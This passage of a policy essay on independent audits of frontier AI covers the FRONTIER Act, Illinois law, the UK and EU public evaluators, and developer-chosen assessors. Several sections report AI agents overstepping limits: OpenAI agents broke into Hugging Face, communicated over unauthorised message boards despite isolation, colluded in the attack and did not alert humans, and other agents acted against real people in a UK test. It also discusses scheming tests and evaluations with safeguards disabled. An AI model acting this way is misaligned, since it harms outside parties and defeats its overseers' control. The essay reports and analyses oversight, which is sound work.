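Once hired, an IVO could request unredacted materials and records, access to staff and systems, and anything else reasonably necessary for its work. The developer would have to respond promptly or face a fine of up to $1 million a day. These powers go far beyond the black-box access most evaluators have today. But the bill does not list model weights, so an IVO that wanted to retrain the model might have to argue that doing so was reasonably necessary.

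Developers could impose security and confidentiality rules, as long as these were reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. An IVO would have to report any material limit on what it could see. An auditor denied access would otherwise have an incentive to keep quiet about it, because admitting it would make the assessment look weaker.

#### From report to reply

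The IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. A senior member of the IVO would sign each report to certify that it was accurate and left out nothing material.

Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that users can get past a filter on questions about viruses. The deadlines would work as follows:

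- By 15 March, the developer tells the IVO how it has fixed the filter or plans to.
- Within seven days of receiving this, the IVO gives its opinion on whether the fix is adequate.
- By 31 March, the developer sends the main findings and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

The developer could be fined for missing these deadlines. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to set rules for when the developer must take corrective action, and does not itself require the developer to carry out every recommendation.

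If the IVO later concluded that new information undermined the report, it would have seven days to send a supplement. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to see whether another team could reproduce a finding.

If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model, initially for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. A developer that ignored such an order could face fines of up to $10 million a day. The IVO could not restrict or suspend a model itself, which seems right for a private body that the public did not elect and cannot remove.

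#### What the public would see

The published report could omit trade secrets, personal information, and details that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It could also omit the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which are roughly the subject of the report. The developer would have to say what kind of information it had removed and why. If an official thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would review it within 30 days and could read the full text.

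The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could see the full report and the evidence behind it. The bill exempts the report and evidence from freedom of information requests, so journalists and researchers could not get them that way. It would therefore be hard for other experts to check the work of an independent verification organization (IVO) the way they checked ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

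### The annual compliance audit, and Illinois

The FRONTIER Act would also require a simpler audit. Every large developer, including the very large ones, would have to hire a third party once a year to check whether it had followed its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. If the framework promised two weeks of testing before each release, the compliance auditor would check whether the developer had done it, while an IVO would assess whether two weeks was long enough.

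Compliance auditors would need relevant expertise but not a licence. Neither they nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and their fee could not depend on the result. They could examine staff and systems as well as documents, but the developer could make them work on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. Even a very careful auditor might find it hard to write a detailed report under those conditions.

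This part of the bill closely resembles an existing Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois went further than California and New York, which had passed similar laws without requiring audits. From 2028, the Illinois act requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent auditor annually.

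The Illinois law entitles auditors to "all materials reasonably necessary" but does not mention staff or systems. An auditor could read the minutes of a meeting that approved a release, but might have no right to question the people who attended, and would then have to rely on what the company wrote down.

Under the Illinois law, the developer keeps the full report and sends the state a redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. Lawmakers evidently thought the state might obtain one, since they exempted any full report it holds from freedom of information requests. But a developer could black out an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret, and the officials enforcing the law might have no easy way to find out.

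The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit would be somewhat better on this point. The bill's audit section gives officials only the redacted report, but a general rule elsewhere requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

| | Federal IVO assessment | Federal compliance audit | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Are the developer's safeguards adequate? | Has the developer followed its own framework? | Has the developer met the state's rules, including by following its own framework? |
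| Auditor | IVO with a federal licence | Competent third party, no licence | Competent third party, no licence |
| Frequency | At least every six months | Yearly | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Access | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials |
| Government access to the full report | Yes | Yes, through the general rule on redactions | No explicit right |
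| Special immunity for the auditor | Yes | No | No |

If Congress passed the federal bill, it would probably end the Illinois audits, because it would bar states from placing new obligations of this kind on developers. The Illinois law already lets a developer comply by instead following a federal law that the state recognises as at least equally strict. The bill would not affect New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, because the city requires those of employers and they do not concern catastrophic risks.

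The federal bill was still before Congress in mid-September 2026. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing in August for a committee to take up the bill in September. Subramanyam also wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

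Some of the companies that would face these audits support them. OpenAI backs parts of the federal bill, including mandatory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law, while three technology industry groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* adds that New York dropped a similar audit requirement from its own law after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

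The support of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that they expect such audits to be tolerable, but it doesn't show that the audits would be weak. A company that already spends heavily on safety may want its competitors to do the same.

### Too few auditors

The clearest practical difficulty is that hardly anyone is ready to do this work. If AAL-1 is the highest level anyone reaches today, few firms can have much experience with deeper audits. When Illinois lawmakers passed their bill, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that about a year and a half remained to build the necessary expertise.

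Auditors also lack an agreed standard. The Illinois law requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but *Illinois passes landmark AI safety bill requiring audits of AI companies* reports that critics cited the lack of nationally recognised standards for AI as a reason to reject the bill. They feared that reviewers would have to make subjective judgements. Accountants can look up how a company should record a lease, but AI auditors have no equivalent rules for how many times a tester should try to get past a filter.

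Requiring auditors to be independent makes the shortage worse. Many of the people who best understand how frontier models work have built them, and may own shares in a developer or hope to return to one. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors. That would protect auditors' judgement, but if someone waits a year before auditing, the methods may have changed.

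However, there would be few companies to audit. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, says it focuses on a "handful of companies", Ripon Advance reports. If six developers counted as very large, IVOs would need to produce at least 12 regular reports a year. A few good teams could do that, though the compliance audits would need more. An IVO could also hire specialists, such as a virology laboratory, for part of an assessment while remaining responsible for the result.

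The FRONTIER Act would not require very large developers to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. These reports should help Congress notice a shortage, but the delay could leave developers without IVO assessments for years if no applicant is good enough.

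Illinois has a fixed date but no licensing body, so it runs the opposite risk, that developers will hire whoever is available. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. If several developers ran trials in 2027, they would train some auditors and find out which tests are practical. Brundage and colleagues would go further and create an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialisms, so that a team could qualify to audit information security before it knew enough to assess biological risks.

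Better records would make scarce auditors more useful. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomes the bill but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events. An accountant can trace a payment because somebody entered it in the books when it was made. The FRONTIER Act requires developers and IVOs to keep each assessment report and its supporting evidence for at least five years, but it does not specify what a developer must record while it trains and tests a model. The Under Secretary could add such a requirement to the rules for frameworks, which would probably save auditors weeks of interviews about who approved what.

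A shortage of auditors is a good reason to introduce deep audits gradually, starting with the companies whose models could do the most damage. Waiting for a mature profession would probably prolong the shortage, because people are unlikely to train for work that nobody has asked them to do.

### Immunity and the incentive to be careful

Investors can sue an auditor who approves false accounts. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs much more protection. If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, the victims generally could not sue the IVO, even if it had been careless. They could sue only over deaths and serious injuries, and they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused them. The exception would not cover property losses, even one of $1 billion. An IVO that had followed the law and the official guidance could not be guilty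 of wilful misconduct.

The immunity seems to remove an important reason for an auditor to spend another week looking for problems. But a catastrophe could lead to claims of a billion dollars or more. An IVO worth $20 million, for example, could pay only a small fraction of them before going bankrupt. Making it liable for the rest would give it no further reason to be careful, but might well make insurance unaffordable and deter competent people from applying. Victims could still sue the developer, which the immunity does not protect and which usually has far more money.

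Losing its licence could concern the IVO just as much, since it would have no business without one. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO's plan turned out to be misleading, if the IVO lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified failed to meet the required level of safety. In the last case, the IVO could avoid revocation by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer had not carried out.

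That last rule gives IVOs a strong reason to speak up, perhaps too strong. An IVO could protect itself by recommending every precaution it could think of, much as doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests. The developer would then have to guess which precautions mattered.

Revocation is also a less credible threat when there are few auditors. If only three IVOs had licences, revoking one licence might leave some developers with nobody to assess them, so the Under Secretary would be tempted to give a careless firm another chance. Accounting has faced this problem since 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, leaving four very large firms instead of five. The threat of lawsuits and of losing its licences had not stopped Andersen from approving those accounts.

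Catastrophes are also rare, so a careless IVO could work for ten years without a disaster exposing its mistakes. Neither lawsuits nor revocation would have much effect unless somebody checked its work in the meantime. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regularly inspects samples of auditors' work and can punish firms for poor audits even if no investor has lost money. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary read an IVO's evidence and order repeat assessments, but it does not require routine inspections.

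The immunity could also be narrower. Brundage and colleagues support legal protection for good-faith auditing, provided the auditor follows established best practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability. The bill requires only that the IVO had a licence at the time of the assessment. Congress could instead protect IVOs that followed the required methods and let victims sue the others, up to an amount an insurer would be willing to cover.

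## The case for public bodies as auditors

A private auditor needs a developer to hire it and probably hopes to be hired again, whereas a government inspector takes no fee from the company. The state can also compel a company to hand over evidence, and it already employs people with security clearances. Some researchers therefore think governments should carry out the most sensitive AI audits themselves, even if they license private firms for the rest.

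To work out which audits those are, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine regimes, most of them American, for inspecting companies. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where a failure could be disastrous, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the evidence was sensitive. At nuclear power stations, for example, they judge the evidence on cybersecurity themselves. Radio devices are less dangerous and far too numerous for officials to test each one, so private parties do most of the testing.

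Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps for choosing an auditor. A government first judges how critical an audit is from the severity and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking and the sensitivity of the evidence. A critical audit needs a public body, or an expert appointed by one. The government then estimates how many audits it will need and how rare the skills are, since officials can manage a few dozen deep investigations more easily than thousands of routine ones. Finally, it uses those answers to choose the kind of auditor. It should let companies choose their own auditors only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

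For advanced AI, public bodies would run the tests that concern critical risks, need grey-box or white-box access and involve sensitive information. Private auditors under public oversight could examine how a company is managed, do most of the security audits and run standard black-box tests.

Stein and colleagues show who does the auditing in the nine cases, but acknowledge that they did not measure how well it works. Giving an audit to a public body achieves little if that body delegates the work back to the company. Aviation is one of the paper's examples of heavy public involvement, yet the US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

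### A biological weapons test and a hiring tool

Suppose a government has to decide who should test whether a new frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, and who should check the hiring tool for bias against older applicants. Stein and colleagues exclude audits of products, so the hiring tool stretches their argument further than they take it. The two audits might compare like this:

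| | Biological weapons test | Bias check on the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Mass deaths | Lost jobs and income, for many people |
| Understanding of the risk | Poor, with few past cases | Fairly good, after decades of discrimination cases |
| Cost of checking | High, because specialists may need the model's internals or a version without safeguards | Low for paired résumés, higher for real hiring records |
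| Sensitivity of the evidence | High, because it could help an attacker | Moderate, because it includes personal data and trade secrets |
| Number of audits | Dozens a year | Possibly thousands a year |
| Suitable auditor | Public body, or experts it appoints | Private auditors under public oversight |

Even the biological test does not have to be entirely secret. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues distinguish writing a test from running it. Private firms struggle to write tests on a large scale with classified material, and cannot do so at all with the most sensitive material. But much of the work needs no security clearance. A university could write questions about how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems, and officials could add questions that draw on classified research. Trager and Stein worked on both papers, so the agreement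 between the papers is not independent support.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU would need hundreds of people for this work. They estimate that gathering evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. If six developers each released four major models a year, and each biological test kept a team of 12 busy for a month, the government would need two full teams for biology alone. Covering four such threats would take 96 people, not counting managers or anyone to design new tests.

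For the hiring tool, a public body could write the rules and inspect a sample of the private auditors' work. It would need to write the rules carefully, because a standardised test can still be a bad one. New York City's standard method for bias audits, for example, leaves out age. The public body would also have to decide whether auditors may pool results from different employers, since pooling hid the problem in the pymetrics data.

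### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the best-known public body of this kind. Leading developers have let it test models before release, and it has also tested models with their safeguards off. Testing without safeguards shows what a model could do for someone who got past them, which an auditor can't learn when the model refuses a dangerous request.

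In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never compromised the network. The institute had versions with the cyber safeguards disabled, so ordinary users could not have obtained this result, and it does not show what the public versions would do. The network also had no active defenders, so a company with an alert security team might fare better.

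The institute has no legal power to demand this access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but points out that it relies on developers' goodwill. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, which it had never done before.

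Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Officials said they wanted to make sure American models were secure before sharing them with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

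A British law could make companies cooperate if they want to sell their models in Britain. It would be much less useful for a model that an American company had not yet released there, especially if the American government had told the company to wait. For now the British government is relying on persuasion. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes an offer of the institute's help with independent evaluation, which companies can decline.

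Relying on developers' goodwill also weakens the claim that public auditors are independent. Although the institute doesn't need a developer's money, it has some reason to avoid conflict with the developer because it needs access to the next model.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission has a stronger legal position. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission, through its AI Office, to evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, which is roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

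The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. A developer that refuses could face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which gives it a stronger reason to cooperate than goodwill alone. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

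The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, including members of a scientific panel that advises the office. The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and an alert can lead to an evaluation. A university virologist on the panel could therefore help start an evaluation and, if appointed, examine the model with access that the university could not have demanded.

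These are powers to investigate, and developers do not need the office's approval before releasing a model. The Act might not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. National authorities are mainly responsible for the hiring tool, although private "notified bodies" assess a few kinds of high-risk system.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American equivalent of the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. These voluntary agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint safety research.

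The Commerce Department renamed the centre in June 2025 and made it the AI industry's main government contact for testing. Its job is to negotiate voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It doesn't need anyone's permission to test models whose weights are public, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

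Other parts of the government now strongly influence who gets access. Stan reports that the request to keep models from Britain came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. In July 2026 CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organizations could use the newest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC story. A developer may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government with this much influence over its business.

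### Staff and speed

Governments generally pay less than AI companies and take longer to hire. Thurnherr and colleagues add that agencies tend to be cautious with taxpayers' money and slow to build skills in new fields, while private firms can risk money on a test that may not work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British institute has attracted strong technical staff despite lower salaries, but warn against overstretching them.

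Relying on one public body also means a single accident can interrupt the work. Britain's AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. After the incident report in August, the institute announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its evaluations.

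More money would help. The British government's latest Budget put £500 million into a group of projects that includes testing frontier AI, but the money must also pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance, so they can expand quickly when several models arrive at once. They also found that public bodies in several industries, including aviation, learned enough from their own inspections to write standard methods, and later passed some of the work to private auditors. The shortage might therefore ease if public bodies do the early audits.

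Countries can save effort by sharing methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links public evaluators from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises outside evaluators on choosing existing tests, running them and making the results comparable. It is useful for routine work that a public body wants to leave to others. But it excludes red-teaming, tests of AI agents and studies of whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task, so it offers little help with the audits that Stein and colleagues would reserve for public bodies.

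### Politics and secrecy

A government that audits AI companies may also want them to beat foreign competitors, and may be one of their customers. When the Commerce Department's CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek, which found the Chinese models behind American ones in performance and security, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well be right, but the department seems less likely to promote a report that embarrassed an American company.

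Governments could reduce this problem by giving the head of an auditing body a fixed term and a legal right to publish. Tests by several countries would also help, because no single government could then suppress a bad result. But the dispute over British access shows that this protection is fragile while nearly all of the best models come from one country.

Secrecy makes political pressure harder to detect. If a public body tests a model and publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it found no problem, found one too dangerous to describe, or gave in to a minister. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued that evaluators should publish as much as they can, including their aims and methods, while withholding details such as dangerous biological data and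 ways around safeguards. The British institute's report on the OpenAI models comes close to this, since it states how often the models succeeded and that the safeguards were off.

Public bodies could list every model they test, the access they had and the date they finished, even when the findings must stay secret. Parliament or Congress could then ask about a missing report.

### Harms outside national security

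When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. CAISI also focuses mainly on security risks, so neither body is likely to do much for a job applicant whom a hiring tool rejects because of her age.

Public bodies also do some work outside security. The British institute has published research in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, and its counterpart in Singapore has written about testing whole systems as people use them, which is closer to what the hiring tool needs. Civil society groups joined industry at the international network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, but an invitation to a meeting is much less than access to a model. NIST tested face recognition for years without considering race, which suggests that a public body may need outsiders to help it choose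 the questions as well as answer them.

Existing regulators can fill some of the gap. The EEOC, which brought the case against iTutorGroup, can demand an employer's records, and a national AI institute could lend it engineers to analyse them. But the problem with the hiring tool is disparate impact, where an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group more than another. In 2025, after an order from President Trump, the EEOC moved to close complaints based only on disparate impact. Rejected applicants can still sue, as they have sued Workday, but they must pay for their own experts and persuade a judge to let them see the evidence.

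## The case for letting developers choose whom to admit

Even the British and American institutes test unreleased models mainly because developers let them, and private evaluators and academics need the same permission. Leading developers no longer dispute that outsiders should test their models, but who should choose those outsiders is less settled. In July 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that everyone at the frontier of AI agreed that outsiders should do this testing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

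The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023, describes its members' approach in a report on third-party assessments. The report assumes that the developer engages the assessor and decides the timing and depth of the assessment. One reason for this is that the developer's staff know the model and how they built it. Suppose their tests put a new model just below the level at which it could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. They would know that someone else should check that result, while an outsider without their knowledge might spend two weeks testing something harmless.

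Developers also worry about leaks. If an assessor loses a document explaining how a safeguard works, the developer may have to rebuild the safeguard, and if someone steals the model's weights, the developer cannot get them back. The Forum therefore wants assessors to show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any, and then to receive only what they need.

The risk of leaks is a good reason to be careful about whom to admit, but a weaker one for leaving the decision entirely to the developer. The developer suffers much of the harm from a leak, whereas the public would suffer most of the harm from a danger that nobody found. A company that considers only the harm to itself will probably admit too few auditors and show them too little.

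### Three jobs for an outside assessor

The Forum argues that different questions call for different assessors, and describes three purposes for bringing one in.

The first is confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own work. They might re-run the biological tests, usually concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a threshold. According to the Forum, this can expose scoring errors or show that a small change in a question's wording changes the answer. Reviewers can also ask whether the questions cover the steps in making a weapon that experts consider hardest, or only general microbiology, and they can examine the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release the model.

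For robustness, outsiders use their own methods. The non-profit METR has its own tasks for measuring whether a model can do AI research by itself. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Other testers try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. These assessors may find a danger that the developer's tests could not have shown, but they usually need more time with the model, and sometimes a version with less safety training.

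In supplementation, outsiders add skills or staff to the developer's own testing. A company without a virologist might hire one to design a laboratory test. The Forum says this work is less about evaluating safety claims, so it is closer to consultancy than to an audit. A company that says it "worked with outside experts" may mean only this kind of help.

A virologist who can design a good laboratory test may be the wrong person to check the statistics or attack the safeguards. A fixed list of approved auditors might not include anyone suited to an unusual risk, and a developer that can choose freely can look outside it.

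The weakness is that the developer's own results also determine how closely anyone checks them. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that models near or past one might benefit from robustness testing too. If the developer has badly underestimated how dangerous its model is, it will ask for confirmation alone when the model also needs robustness testing. The Forum even allows the developer's own employees to take part in some open-ended assessments, if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original tests.

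### METR's investigation at OpenAI

When a developer invites an assessor, the two normally start by agreeing on the questions, the material and the time available. The assessor accepts confidentiality terms, does the work and sends the developer a draft to check for secrets before publication. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good example because the investigators published many of the terms.

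On 28 July METR described what an independent investigation of such an incident could look like. The next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI to join an investigation the company was already running. METR had no legal power to insist on anything. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in total. METR took no fee, but it accepted roughly $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

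*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists seven questions that the agreement covered, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid what they were doing. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

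OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July, and the investigators' evidence supported this. But the scope excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards, which had been going on since May, and their compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

#### What METR could see

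The main evidence was a set of transcripts recording what each agent did and its unedited written reasoning. METR also received about 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had used, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The original plan was for a single visit of two days. OpenAI then invited the team back twice, and the evidence improved considerably:

| Visit | Transcripts available | How complete they were |
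|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, about 285 by the end | Unclear, so METR could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | They held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | They held a bit over 90 per cent of activity on the message board |

OpenAI had picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. During the second visit, METR traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample, got a similar result and supplied the missing transcripts. If METR had left after two days, as planned, it would have described the incident from less than a third of the activity.

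#### What METR could not see

METR could not run the main model involved, an internal research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to request each set of data and rely on the company's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though they noticed no sign of redaction.

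METR had far too much material to read by hand, so it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. Wijk and colleagues say they found no case of the model lying to them, but are not confident they would have noticed.

The agreement excluded the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the security breach had spread, as well as the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes. It also left out how training had produced the behaviour. METR had called for independent investigators to examine such causes and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

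#### Who controlled publication

OpenAI let METR describe the general scope and terms of the work, but could remove any other information that was not already public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 word-for-word quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

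The two organisations tried to agree on how to tell readers about each redaction. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. This is a useful safeguard because readers can at least see that METR does not think the company hid a major finding. OpenAI sent its last redactions on 24 August, and METR published two days later, at the same time as OpenAI's own report, which METR had not seen.

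The findings reflected poorly on OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but METR found none that tried to alert a human. The public learned this about six weeks after the attack ended, which is quick for an investigation of this size.

So an invited assessor can publish bad news, and a willing developer can provide a lot of evidence quickly. But the report covers what the agents did in much more depth than whether OpenAI had been careless. The second question may matter more to a customer deciding whether to trust the company, and METR had agreed not to investigate it.

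### The White House accord

METR's agreement covered a single incident. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord that calls for outside checks as a regular practice. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
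- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external "auditor or evaluator" also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

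It originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company would set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. They would also have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim for the board committee to meet by then.

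Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if it received no report for a year. The auditor's task has also been reworded. Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, but the December statement now describes the task as monitoring the safety of models, which is a different and potentially much larger job.

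The accord also does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the omissions matter. One company could hire a team to test its controls for three months, another could hire a firm to read its policy documents for a week, and both could say they had kept the promise.

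Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed at the White House that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. None of the commitments with deadlines requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. An audit that only the board reads might still make the company safer, but it would give the public little reason for confidence.

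### How the EU Code of Practice limits the choice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets developers choose their outside evaluators, within limits. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, generally requires signatories to have independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risks, in addition to doing their own testing. The evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and suitable information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

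A developer does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already met the Code's conditions for comparison. The second is when the developer searched early (the Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days) but could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

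The second exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it depends on developers searching honestly. A developer could write a call so demanding, or offer such poor terms, that nobody suitable applied. A public call makes this harder to hide, because rejected applicants would know they had applied. The companies that set the White House deadlines on 3 December left themselves only four weeks to find an auditor, so a public call of that length would have taken nearly all of the time.

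After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access for research, including to versions with fewer safeguards, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. Signatories still decide whom to admit, but they must publish the criteria they use to judge applications. A university team can therefore apply without waiting for an invitation, and if the developer turns it down, the team can compare the reasons with the criteria.

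Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. But signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other developers have to show it another way. That gives the Code more force than the White House accord, which is also voluntary.

### Refusing or withdrawing access

The main objection to access by invitation is that a developer can refuse it or stop offering it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the British institute, and it needed nobody's consent to do so. A developer with something to hide can invite no one, so the incidents that outsiders investigate may not be the worst ones.

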